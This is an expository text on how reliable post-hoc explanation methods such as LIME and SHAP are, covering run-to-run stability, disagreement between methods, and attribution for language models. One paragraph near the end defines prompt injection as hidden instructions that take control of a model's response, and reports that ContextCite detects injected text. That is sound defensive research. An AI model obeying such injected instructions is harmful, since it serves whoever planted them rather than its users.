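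### How people use the explanations

A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited in Galinkin's 2022 review *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, found that even data scientists tended to misuse explanations from tools like SHAP and to rely on them too heavily. Other experiments in the review found that even a wrong explanation could increase some users' trust in a model, and that people tended to believe an algorithm was correct even when its explanations were random.

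Explanations don't always increase trust. In the wolf and husky experiment, LIME's highlighting lowered trust in the classifier by showing that it relied on snow. But few faults are that obvious, and a reader can't tell whether an attribution for a loan term is correct just by looking at it.

Galinkin also describes a study by Arora and colleagues in which participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its verdict while keeping the review's meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help them. They did significantly better with the coefficients of a single linear model trained to imitate the language model across all reviews. Galinkin concludes that relying on current explanation methods may be worse than not using them. The experiment supports the weaker claim that local explanations didn't help people predict what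 an edit would do.

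## Stability across runs and across similar inputs

Suppose the lender runs LIME twice on the refused applicant and gets two different rankings. Neither the forest nor the applicant's record has changed, so the difference comes entirely from LIME and is a defect. Now suppose the lender runs LIME on two applicants whose records differ only in loan length, 24 months for one and 25 for the other, and again gets two different rankings. This difference may also be noise, but the forest might really treat the two applicants differently, and then the explanations should differ.

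Researchers often call both problems instability, so a claim that a method is "unstable" could mean either.

### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so each run fits the surrogate to different records. In the two-feature model used earlier, a fit that weights all four combinations equally has coefficients of 0.35 and 0.45. A real run draws a few more of one combination than another, which shifts the coefficients slightly. With $N$ perturbations, each coefficient's standard deviation across runs is about

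$$\frac{2 \times 0.125}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where 0.125 is the size of the surrogate's error on each record.

| Perturbations | Standard deviation of each coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 0.0125 |
| 5,000 | 0.0035 |

Halving the spread takes four times as many queries. Going from 25 perturbations to 100 would cut the share of runs that rank the two features in the wrong order from roughly one in twelve to about one in 400.

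The coefficients vary more between runs when the surrogate fits badly. The black box always returns the same output for the same record, so if that output were a weighted sum of the features, the surrogate would fit without error and every run would produce nearly the same coefficients.

Feature selection adds a separate source of variation. *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), which is unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues, demonstrated this with a model that was an exact weighted sum of three independent features, with coefficients 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 samples, Lasso picked the third feature before the second in about 20% of runs. Ordinary least squares on all three features would always have recovered the exact coefficients. Lasso adds features one by one, and the effects of features it hasn't added yet act like noise when it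 chooses the next.

They also trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case, with 1,000 perturbations per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

Among 20 runs on this case, 61% of pairs had the same top feature, which is consistent with one feature ranking first in 15 runs and another in five. For longer lists, Zhou and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.59 for the top five features. Two five-feature lists score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three.

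That case was worse than most. Over 50 cases, the averages were 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, they were only 0.54 and 0.34. LIME now defaults to 5,000 perturbations for tables, which would cut the spread of the coefficients by a factor of about 2.2. These experiments therefore probably overstate the problem for someone using the defaults on a small table.

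Zhou and colleagues tested LIME on a function whose correct feature ranking they knew. Runs disagreed only on the order of features with almost equal importance. Such a swap may not matter to someone who sees the importance scores, but it matters more if a lender reports only the top four reasons, because chance then decides which of the two reasons the applicant is given.

### Measuring agreement between runs

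Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores, each from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average percentage of features that two runs have in common. Suppose two runs select loan term, checking balance and credit history, and a third replaces credit history with age. One pair of runs shares all three features and the other two pairs share two out of three, so the VSI is 78.

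The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it calculates the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these percentages over all features. If the loan term's intervals in three runs were 0.10 to 0.14, 0.12 to 0.16 and 0.15 to 0.19, two of the three pairs would overlap, and the loan term would score 67.

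Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a boosted-tree model of loan applications from several Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, keeping seven features each time. The explanations agreed when the kernel width and penalty were suitable but varied widely between runs when they were badly chosen. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so lenders have little reason not to check the stability of their explanations.

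A low CSI is a useful warning, but a high CSI does not guarantee that the coefficients are stable. If the confidence intervals are accurate, two of them overlap about 99% of the time, however wide they are. The two-feature model would therefore score about 99 with only 25 perturbations, even though its coefficients would vary a lot.

### Remedies for LIME and their costs

S-LIME adds perturbations until the selection of features is stable. Whenever Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and estimates the chance that a fresh sample would reverse their order. If the chance is too high, it calculates how many perturbations it needs and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 perturbations leave a 20% chance of reversal and the target is 5%, it needs about 3,800.

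This made all 20 runs agree on the top four features in the breast-cancer case, but it requires more queries. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 perturbations for the cancer forest and 100,000 for the sepsis network, compared with 1,000 for plain LIME. They set a limit because no number of perturbations can separate two features that are exactly tied.

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, replaces random perturbations with existing training records. It clusters the records, uses nearest neighbours to match the input to a cluster, and fits the surrogate to the records in that cluster. The same input then always gets the same explanation. Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may fit badly where there are few records. DLIME also needs the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

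DLIME makes repeated runs agree, but it doesn't remove sampling error. A lender with a different set of past applicants might get a different explanation for the same person and model, and repeated runs would not reveal this. Fixing LIME's random seed has a similar drawback, because a different seed might give a different explanation.

OptiLIME gives up some fit for stability by using the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen R², because coefficients vary less when the data points are more spread out. Finding this width takes extra queries. In one example, Visani and colleagues allowed 20 random tries and 40 guided ones, so a single explanation took about 60 runs of LIME.

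BayesLIME and BayesSHAP estimate the noise in an explanation but don't remove it. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) give each coefficient a credible interval, a range that should contain the coefficient with a stated probability. The interval is centred on the value that LIME or KernelSHAP would have produced from the same perturbations, and computing it requires no extra queries to the model.

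After a small first batch, the method can estimate the total number of perturbations needed for a given precision:

$$N \approx \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi}\left(\frac{1.96}{W}\right)^2$$

Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's average weighted squared error, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $W$ is half the width of the coefficient's 95% interval. In the two-feature model with equal weights, $s^2$ is 0.0156, so an interval of ±0.05 takes about 96 perturbations and one of ±0.025 takes about 384. For images of the handwritten digit 4, meeting the strictest targets took from 200 to 20,000 perturbations depending on the image, so no fixed default could suit all of them.

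BayesLIME can also prioritise perturbations where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. For photographs of French bulldogs, explanations settled within a couple of hundred queries with this "focused sampling", compared with over 1,000 with random sampling.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the value computed from 10,000. For a forest trained on German Credit, the 95% intervals contained that value 96.9% of the time with BayesLIME and 89.6% with BayesSHAP, so the BayesSHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow. The lowest figure in any test was 87.9%, for BayesSHAP on the COMPAS data. Because the value from 10,000 perturbations is itself a LIME or SHAP result, the test shows that the intervals mostly capture sampling error, but not whether the coefficients describe the model correctly.

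### Sampling error in SHAP

KernelSHAP's attributions also vary between runs because it samples subsets of features. The refused applicant's attribution didn't have this sampling noise because it came from TreeSHAP. But an auditor who could only query the forest would have to use a sampling method.

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) compared several such methods on eight datasets where they could calculate the exact values. Each method got 40 queries per feature, which would be 680 for the 17-feature credit model. They used a single reference record, so each query took one run of the model. The error is the squared distance from the exact attributions, divided by the squared size of those attributions.

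| Method | Mean squared relative error | Square root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Permutation SHAP adds the features in random orders and averages their contributions. Leverage SHAP uses the same regression as KernelSHAP but samples subsets differently. KernelSHAP draws subsets in proportion to their kernel weight, so with 17 features, about 31% of its draws have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent. Leverage SHAP samples every subset size equally often (*PolySHAP*, 2026), so that share falls to 12.5%.

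Better sampling reduces the error but doesn't necessarily change how quickly the error falls as the number of queries grows. *Adalina* (2026) derives limits on the number of queries that an unbiased version of KernelSHAP needs under two sampling methods. For both methods, halving the allowed error quadruples the limit.

Tree MSR fits boosted trees to the black box's outputs, calculates the trees' Shapley values, and uses sampling only to estimate the correction needed where the trees are wrong. More queries also improve the trees, so the error can fall faster than the square-root rule predicts. At the budget in the table, KernelSHAP would need roughly 6.5 times as many queries to match Tree MSR. With few queries, the trees approximate the model poorly, and Witter and colleagues found KernelSHAP more accurate. Half of the black boxes were random forests, which should suit a method built on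 trees, but Tree MSR also beat KernelSHAP on the four neural networks.

Many of the best methods also use paired sampling, which means that whenever they query a subset, they also query its complement. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for each subset and its complement. In the two-feature model, these differences are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both features against neither, and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for the first alone against the second alone. The attributions are (0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 0.35 and (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. Adding 10 to both single-feature outputs would change neither attribution, so fitting such shared changes is wasted effort.

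Their method, OddSHAP, models only those differences. With 10,000 queries, its mean squared error was at least six times lower than Leverage SHAP's, and 62 times lower for a cancer model with 30 features. With about 100 queries per feature, it had the best average rank of 11 methods, although Tree MSR was slightly more accurate on a language model and an image model. Below ten queries per feature, OddSHAP uses the Shapley values of a fitted tree model instead. Its own computing time grows with the cube of the number of queries, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting how many interactions it fits when there are many queries.

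### Explaining two similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of sensitivity to the input in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, and the double bars measure distance. An upper bound on this ratio is a Lipschitz constant. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

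*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) summarises the finding that LIME's explanations could be stable for linear models but weren't always stable for non-linear ones. This is hard to interpret because the instability can have two causes. A non-linear model responds differently at different points, so its explanations should change. A linear surrogate also fits such a model less well, which makes LIME noisier.

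The measure can't separate these causes. In the two-feature model with 100 perturbations, two explanations of the *same* input typically differ by about 0.05. The same amount of noise would contribute about 0.5 to the ratio for two inputs 0.1 apart, and 5 for two inputs 0.01 apart.

Slack and colleagues' results suggest that such noise matters in practice. With the same number of perturbations, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP using focused sampling were on average 53% more stable by this measure than LIME and SHAP. The exception was BayesSHAP on German Credit, where there was no significant difference. The Bayesian methods calculate their coefficients in the same way as the originals, so the improvement probably came from better perturbations, which would mean that much of the earlier sensitivity was noise.

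Even without noise, LIME can give very different explanations for two inputs that the model treats almost identically. In the earlier example of a linear model with four bins between −10 and 10, suppose the true coefficient is 1. LIME's coefficient is then 3.33 for an input of 4.99, just below a bin edge, and 10 for an input of 5.01, just above it.

Scores for different methods also aren't directly comparable. For a linear model, a surrogate that reports slopes gives the same explanation for every input, so its ratio is zero. Exact marginal SHAP values change with the input, and their ratio equals the largest coefficient. SHAP would look less stable although both explanations are correct.

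A lender who gets different explanations for the 24-month and 25-month applicants should first run the explainer several times on each. If the explanations differ as much between runs on the same applicant as between the two applicants, the difference is probably noise. Otherwise, the lender can change only the loan term and check whether the forest's prediction jumps.

### Stable but wrong

Explanations can be stable or precise and still be wrong. A program that printed the same list for every applicant would get perfect stability scores, 100 on both of Visani and colleagues' indices and zero on the Lipschitz measure. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with five bins, LIME's coefficients were wrongly close to zero, and more perturbations would only narrow BayesLIME's intervals around those values.

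Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem using synthetic data, where they knew which features mattered. The data had eight features and six regions, and a different set of three features decided the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that decided the label locally. For one of these points, drawing perturbations from a range one-tenth as wide recovered the right features, whereas more runs at the original setting would have kept returning the wrong ones.

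They were less careful with COMPAS. They trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels, and LIME named the same five features, including race and age, in run after run for two defendants. Partly because of this consistency, they considered the explanations trustworthy and thought COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. But they had included race among the forest's inputs, so Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis applies here too. LIME would have named race just as consistently even if COMPAS itself never used it.

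## Disagreement between explanation methods

Suppose LIME and SHAP each explain a loan refusal with a list of features that stays the same on every run, but the two lists differ. Sampling more perturbations won't reconcile them, because sampling noise isn't causing the difference. The lender has to decide which list to believe and which to give the applicant.

### Measuring disagreement

LIME and SHAP measure different quantities, so their raw numbers can differ even when both are correct. It makes more sense to compare which features each method ranks highest, in what order and with which signs. Here are two invented lists for one applicant, ranked by absolute size.

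| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan term | +0.20 | 1 | +0.16 | 1 |
| Checking balance | +0.12 | 2 | −0.04 | 4 |
| Credit history | −0.08 | 3 | −0.11 | 2 |
| Age | +0.05 | 4 | +0.01 | 5 |
| Savings | +0.02 | 5 | +0.07 | 3 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed six measures of disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Four of them compare only the highest-ranked features in each explanation, here the top four.

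| Measure | What it counts | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | features in both top fours | 3/4 |
| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign | 2/4 |
| Rank agreement | those in the same position | 1/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order in both lists | 7/10 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient | 0.5 |

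Spearman's coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With $n$ features and a difference $d$ between each feature's two ranks, it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times 24} = 0.5$$

A feature agreement of 3/4 is the lowest possible score here, because two top-four lists drawn from the same five features must share at least three. These measures mean little unless we know what scores to expect by chance.

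### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed. One described two explanations of a loan denial: a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

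They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a neural network's gradient. The data were COMPAS (seven features), a version of German Credit with 20 features, news sentences and photographs. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so sampling noise can't explain much of what they found. For COMPAS, they used all 128 subsets of features, which gave exact Shapley values.

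For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Feature agreement looked somewhat better, but the researchers compared the top five of seven features, so it couldn't fall below 0.6 and would average 0.71 for two random rankings.

Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, and Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more features allow more possible rankings. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On the news sentences, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1, although chance would give only about 0.02.

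On photographs, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely. When both explained a prediction in terms of the same image regions, their rank correlation was 0.90 and their feature agreement was 0.95. But when two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels, their correlation was 0.001. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues report results separately for each kind of data and give no overall median. A single figure would be of little use because the correlations vary so widely.

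### How practitioners choose

In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed best. Even so, participants said in 68% of their responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

When asked which explanation they would rely on, the participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and some participants preferred the newer paper. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying when the aim is to find a model's faults,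 because an explanation that exposes a fault will often look wrong. Someone who expected a husky detector to rely on the animal would have rejected the explanation that highlighted snow.

Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered disagreement between explanation methods. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed an arbitrary rule or no answer, represents 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small to show how common this is in the profession, but it's hard to see what better rule the 12 should have used.

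### The argument from free choice

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues, considers what happens when the person choosing the explanation method has something to gain from the choice.

1. A lender and a refused applicant have opposed interests. The applicant may want to contest the decision, and the lender wants an explanation that nobody can contest.
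2. The lender has to make choices that affect the explanation. It picks the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and sometimes the reference data.
3. No correct explanation exists against which anyone could check these choices. Tests can rule out absurd methods, such as one that ignores the model, but they leave many reasonable ones.
4. The lender can therefore pick whichever reasonable explanation suits it, without falsifying anything or breaking a rule.

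A team debugging its own model faces the same ambiguity but has good reason to pick the most informative explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for such debugging.

Their experiments mostly support the second premise. They applied four methods to one person's income prediction from a boosted-tree model. SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE gave its largest to the ninth. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a person who got the same prediction from both. A lender could defend either model on its accuracy and so obtain either explanation.

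Counterfactual explanations name a change that would have reversed the decision. On the German Credit dataset, a typical black-box model had more than 100 of these for each applicant. Fewer than half of the changes that reversed a boosted-tree model's decision also reversed the decision of a logistic regression that had originally agreed with it.

On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels, so a plausible-looking explanation isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

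The third premise is the weakest, at least as a general claim. Whether the model uses race at all has a correct answer, even if there may be no uniquely correct way to say how much each feature contributed. Exact marginal SHAP values never give credit to an input that the model ignores, so a lender that computes them honestly can't blame such an input for a decision. The experiments also illustrate how much explanations can vary, but they don't measure how often a lender could find one that hides a particular feature.

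Bordt and colleagues suggest that an outside examiner who can query the model should test its decisions for discrimination directly and ignore the lender's explanations. An examiner with full access to the code and data could also catch tampering, but would still struggle to argue that one accurate model was less appropriate than another.

### Are the methods answering different questions?

The usual reply is that LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they should not be expected to agree. Sarpong and Commey take this view, which has considerable merit. In the earlier linear model of loan length, SHAP gave −0.08 to the applicant who wanted a 12-month loan, while a method that reports slopes would give +0.01. Both numbers are right despite their opposite signs, because SHAP compares the loan with the average one and the slope describes the effect of an extra month.

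Some of Krishna and colleagues' results fit this reply well, because the methods that agreed were those that compute similar quantities. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the coefficient. Gradient × Input returns the coefficient times the feature's value, and so does Integrated Gradients if its baseline is zero.

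Sarpong and Commey suggest several checks before calling a disagreement real. Both methods should explain the same output, such as a probability, divide the input into the same features, compare the prediction with the same baseline, and treat absent features the same way. The analyst should also rerun each method with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is approximation error.

With SHAP, specifying the output, the features, the reference data and whether absent features are drawn from a marginal or conditional distribution determines exactly one set of Shapley values for a given model. LIME is harder to pin down because someone must also choose a kernel width, and an ordinary question about a loan doesn't imply a particular one.

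But an applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" doesn't specify any of these things, and neither does the American duty to state accurate reasons. Somebody has to turn the request into a precise question, and at present the lender usually does. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the reply and say that the difference between methods is their point. If the lender can choose the question after seeing the answers, it doesn't help the applicant that each answer is correct.

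Fixing the question also leaves the lender free to choose the model, as the diabetes example showed.

### Equally good models with different rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that correlation between features limits what any ranking of them can do. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Retraining it with a different random seed could change which feature ranks higher, and so change the reason the lender gives for a decision.

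The paper considers three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places each feature above every feature with a lower importance score in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, a property unrelated to SHAP's completeness.

The proof uses two models, one that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. A stable and complete ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. Therefore no ranking can have all three properties.

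The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that two models exist that rank the features in opposite orders. The premise doesn't require the models to be equally accurate. A separate theorem shows that equally accurate models with opposite rankings exist when the features are interchangeable in the data. If a model relies on the first feature, swapping the two inputs gives a model that relies on the second and has the same average error. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, so how much the theorem matters depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking.

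Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In simulations where two features had a correlation of 0.7, their order differed in 53% of pairs of retrained models when their effects were equal, but in no pairs when the effects differed by 0.2 or more. At a correlation of 0.99, the order still differed in 48% of pairs when the effects differed by 1.0. However, for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives 48% and another gives zero, so it is uncertain how much the effects must differ for rankings to be stable.

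The work is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. Its title page names no journal or conference, so it's safest to treat it as unreviewed. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the theorem, which makes a logical error unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the premises describe the models people train.

The theorem concerns overall importance scores across retrained models, not conflicts between LIME and SHAP. A ranking for one fixed model can be both faithful and complete, and Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes each model's values correctly. The refused applicant could therefore get an accurate ranking for the forest that made the decision, even if next month's forest would have a different one.

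One remedy, DASH, averages the importance scores from at least 25 retrained models and reports a tie when it can't tell which of two features matters more. A lender could then name income and the debt ratio jointly as reasons for refusing an applicant. The average reflects the training process more accurately, but it may describe the model that refused the applicant less accurately than that model's own scores would.

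### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that any study using attributions should report ten things.

| Item | What a study of the loan model might state |
| --- | --- |
| Model and output | a random forest; the predicted probability of default |
| Features and display | 17 columns; signed values, largest first |
| Reference data | which past applicants, and how many |
| Meaning of absence | marginal or conditional |
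| Sampling design | how the method picks subsets or perturbations |
| Properties | whether attributions add up, and which other guarantees hold |
| Approximation | number of queries, random seeds, spread between runs |
| Sanity check | whether explanations change for a model trained on shuffled labels |
| Quality scores | at least one for faithfulness and one for stability |
| Known failures | for example, correlated features |

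Stating whether SHAP values are marginal or conditional, and which reference data they use, would settle many apparent disagreements. Readers could see why the numbers differ and, if they had the model and data, repeat the calculation. The sanity check would catch cases like the breast cancer classifier, whose explanations barely depended on whether the labels were real.

A disclosure form wouldn't settle which question the applicant is entitled to have answered. A lender could also try 20 combinations of settings, report the most flattering one and still complete the form truthfully, because no item covers the discarded combinations. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the output to be explained, the reference data and the treatment of absent features before the lender sees any explanations, though the lender would still choose the model.

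## Explaining language models with LIME and SHAP

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) proves that when LIME explains a text classifier by deleting words at random, its coefficients approach fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, and derives a formula for those values. The result holds for any classifier with bounded outputs, as long as LIME doesn't select features first. It also implies that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees.

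For simple classifiers, the formula gives sensible answers. One of the paper's examples is a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a very wide kernel and a long review containing all three words, the formula gives "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, the other two words about 0.2 each, and every other word roughly zero. The Shapley values are similar, at 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. A method that deleted only one word at a time would give all three words zero, because the output stays at 1 whichever one is missing.

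Mardaoui and Garreau also studied linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one document and rare in others. For these classifiers, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF score.

The proof is little help in choosing the number of perturbations. The number it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at LIME's default kernel width, includes a factor with 70 digits. The evidence that the default of 5,000 works is experimental. Over 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the predicted ones. The kernel width remains a problem because it can change a coefficient's sign. In one review, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a narrow width and positive at the default. Mardaoui and Garreau left more complex models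 to future work, so the theory doesn't show that LIME works on a large language model.

### Turning an answer into a number

LIME and SHAP need a number to explain, but a language model returns text. If analysts can see the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word), they usually keep the original answer fixed and calculate how likely the model is to write it after each deletion from the prompt. The same deletion then always gives the same number, so the only noise comes from the choice of deletions. But the number depends on the answer's exact wording, so it falls even when a deletion only makes the model state the same fact in other words.

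Many commercial models return only text, so the explainer has to request a new answer for every perturbed prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) measures similarity by the words the two answers share. This can miss a reversal of meaning. If all words count equally, "the loan was approved" and "the loan was not approved" have a similarity of 0.89 out of 1.

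Language models also usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The similarity score can therefore fall below 1 even if the explainer deletes nothing. Sending the full prompt several times would show how large this noise is.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods of turning a model's answers into numbers. Some pairs of methods ranked the parts of the input very similarly, but rankings based on the model's own probabilities differed clearly from the others. The paper recommends using those probabilities when they are available, because the resulting explanations did well on every score tested. However, in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought explanations were faithful to the model when they were based on BERTScore, a measure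 of similarity between texts, than when they were based on probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the survey measured perceived rather than actual fidelity.

### Broken text and paid queries

Deleting words produces off-data inputs, because language models are rarely trained on text with random gaps. Some methods replace each deleted word with a placeholder, but text full of placeholders is also unusual. Deleting whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the middle sentence is deleted, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

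Each query also takes money or computing time. A text of 20 sentences has 2^20 subsets, or 1,048,576. At a tenth of a cent and one second per query, running all of them one after another would cost about $1,049 and take 12 days. A sample of 256 subsets would cost 26 cents and take just over four minutes. Querying a smaller model in place of the one being explained can save more, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful attributions.

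### Finding the sentences behind a statement

ContextCite explains which parts of a supplied text, such as a retrieved web page, led a model to make a particular statement. It deletes each sentence with a probability of one half and records the probability $p$ of the original statement. It then uses Lasso to fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because log-odds can take any value, as a linear model's predictions can, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Every perturbation counts equally.

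Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 queries per explanation. The number of queries can be smaller than the number of sentences in the text because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the queries needed increase mainly with the number of those relevant sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed only 32 queries for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

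Two tests measured ContextCite's fidelity. One deletes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures how much less likely the original statement becomes. The other deletes random sets of sentences and checks whether the surrogate ranks the effects correctly. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat attributions based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. It also beat KernelSHAP in the first test, especially with few queries, probably because KernelSHAP favours subsets with nearly everything present or nearly everything absent. Deleting one sentence out of 98 gives information about only that sentence, while deleting half of them gives some information about all 98.

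The surrogate was less accurate when the features were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. They also expect the linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, since any one of them is enough for the model. If five sentences state a fact and ContextCite deletes each half the time, an unpenalised linear fit to a yes-or-no output would give each sentence a sixteenth of the score a single copy would get. They recommend checking each explanation on a few deletions left out of the fit, which takes little compute and would catch many bad fits.

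A source sentence can support a statement and still get a low score. The model may have learned the fact in training and not needed the sentence, or the statement may follow from something the model has already written. If the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source, because ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place while it deletes parts of the source text.

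These scores can be used to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take control of the model's response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This was true of their largest set, at 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, but the rates were 90% and 85% on two sets of about 20 attacks each against a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. In one apparent miss, the model had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model turned out to refuse even without the injection.

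### Starting with sentences and moving to words

MExGen, a method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, limits the number of features by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it this way to explain answers by three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One version, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate using a number of queries proportional to the number of features, so at ten queries per feature, 20 sentences would take 200 queries. C-LIME deletes only a few features at a time, so its neighbourhood is much narrower than ContextCite's. Another version, L-SHAP, scores each feature by deleting it together with different combinations of nearby features in the text.

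To test fidelity, the researchers deleted up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better, but scores in different rows aren't comparable. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text, received at least as many queries as C-LIME.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One at a time | PartitionSHAP |
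| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
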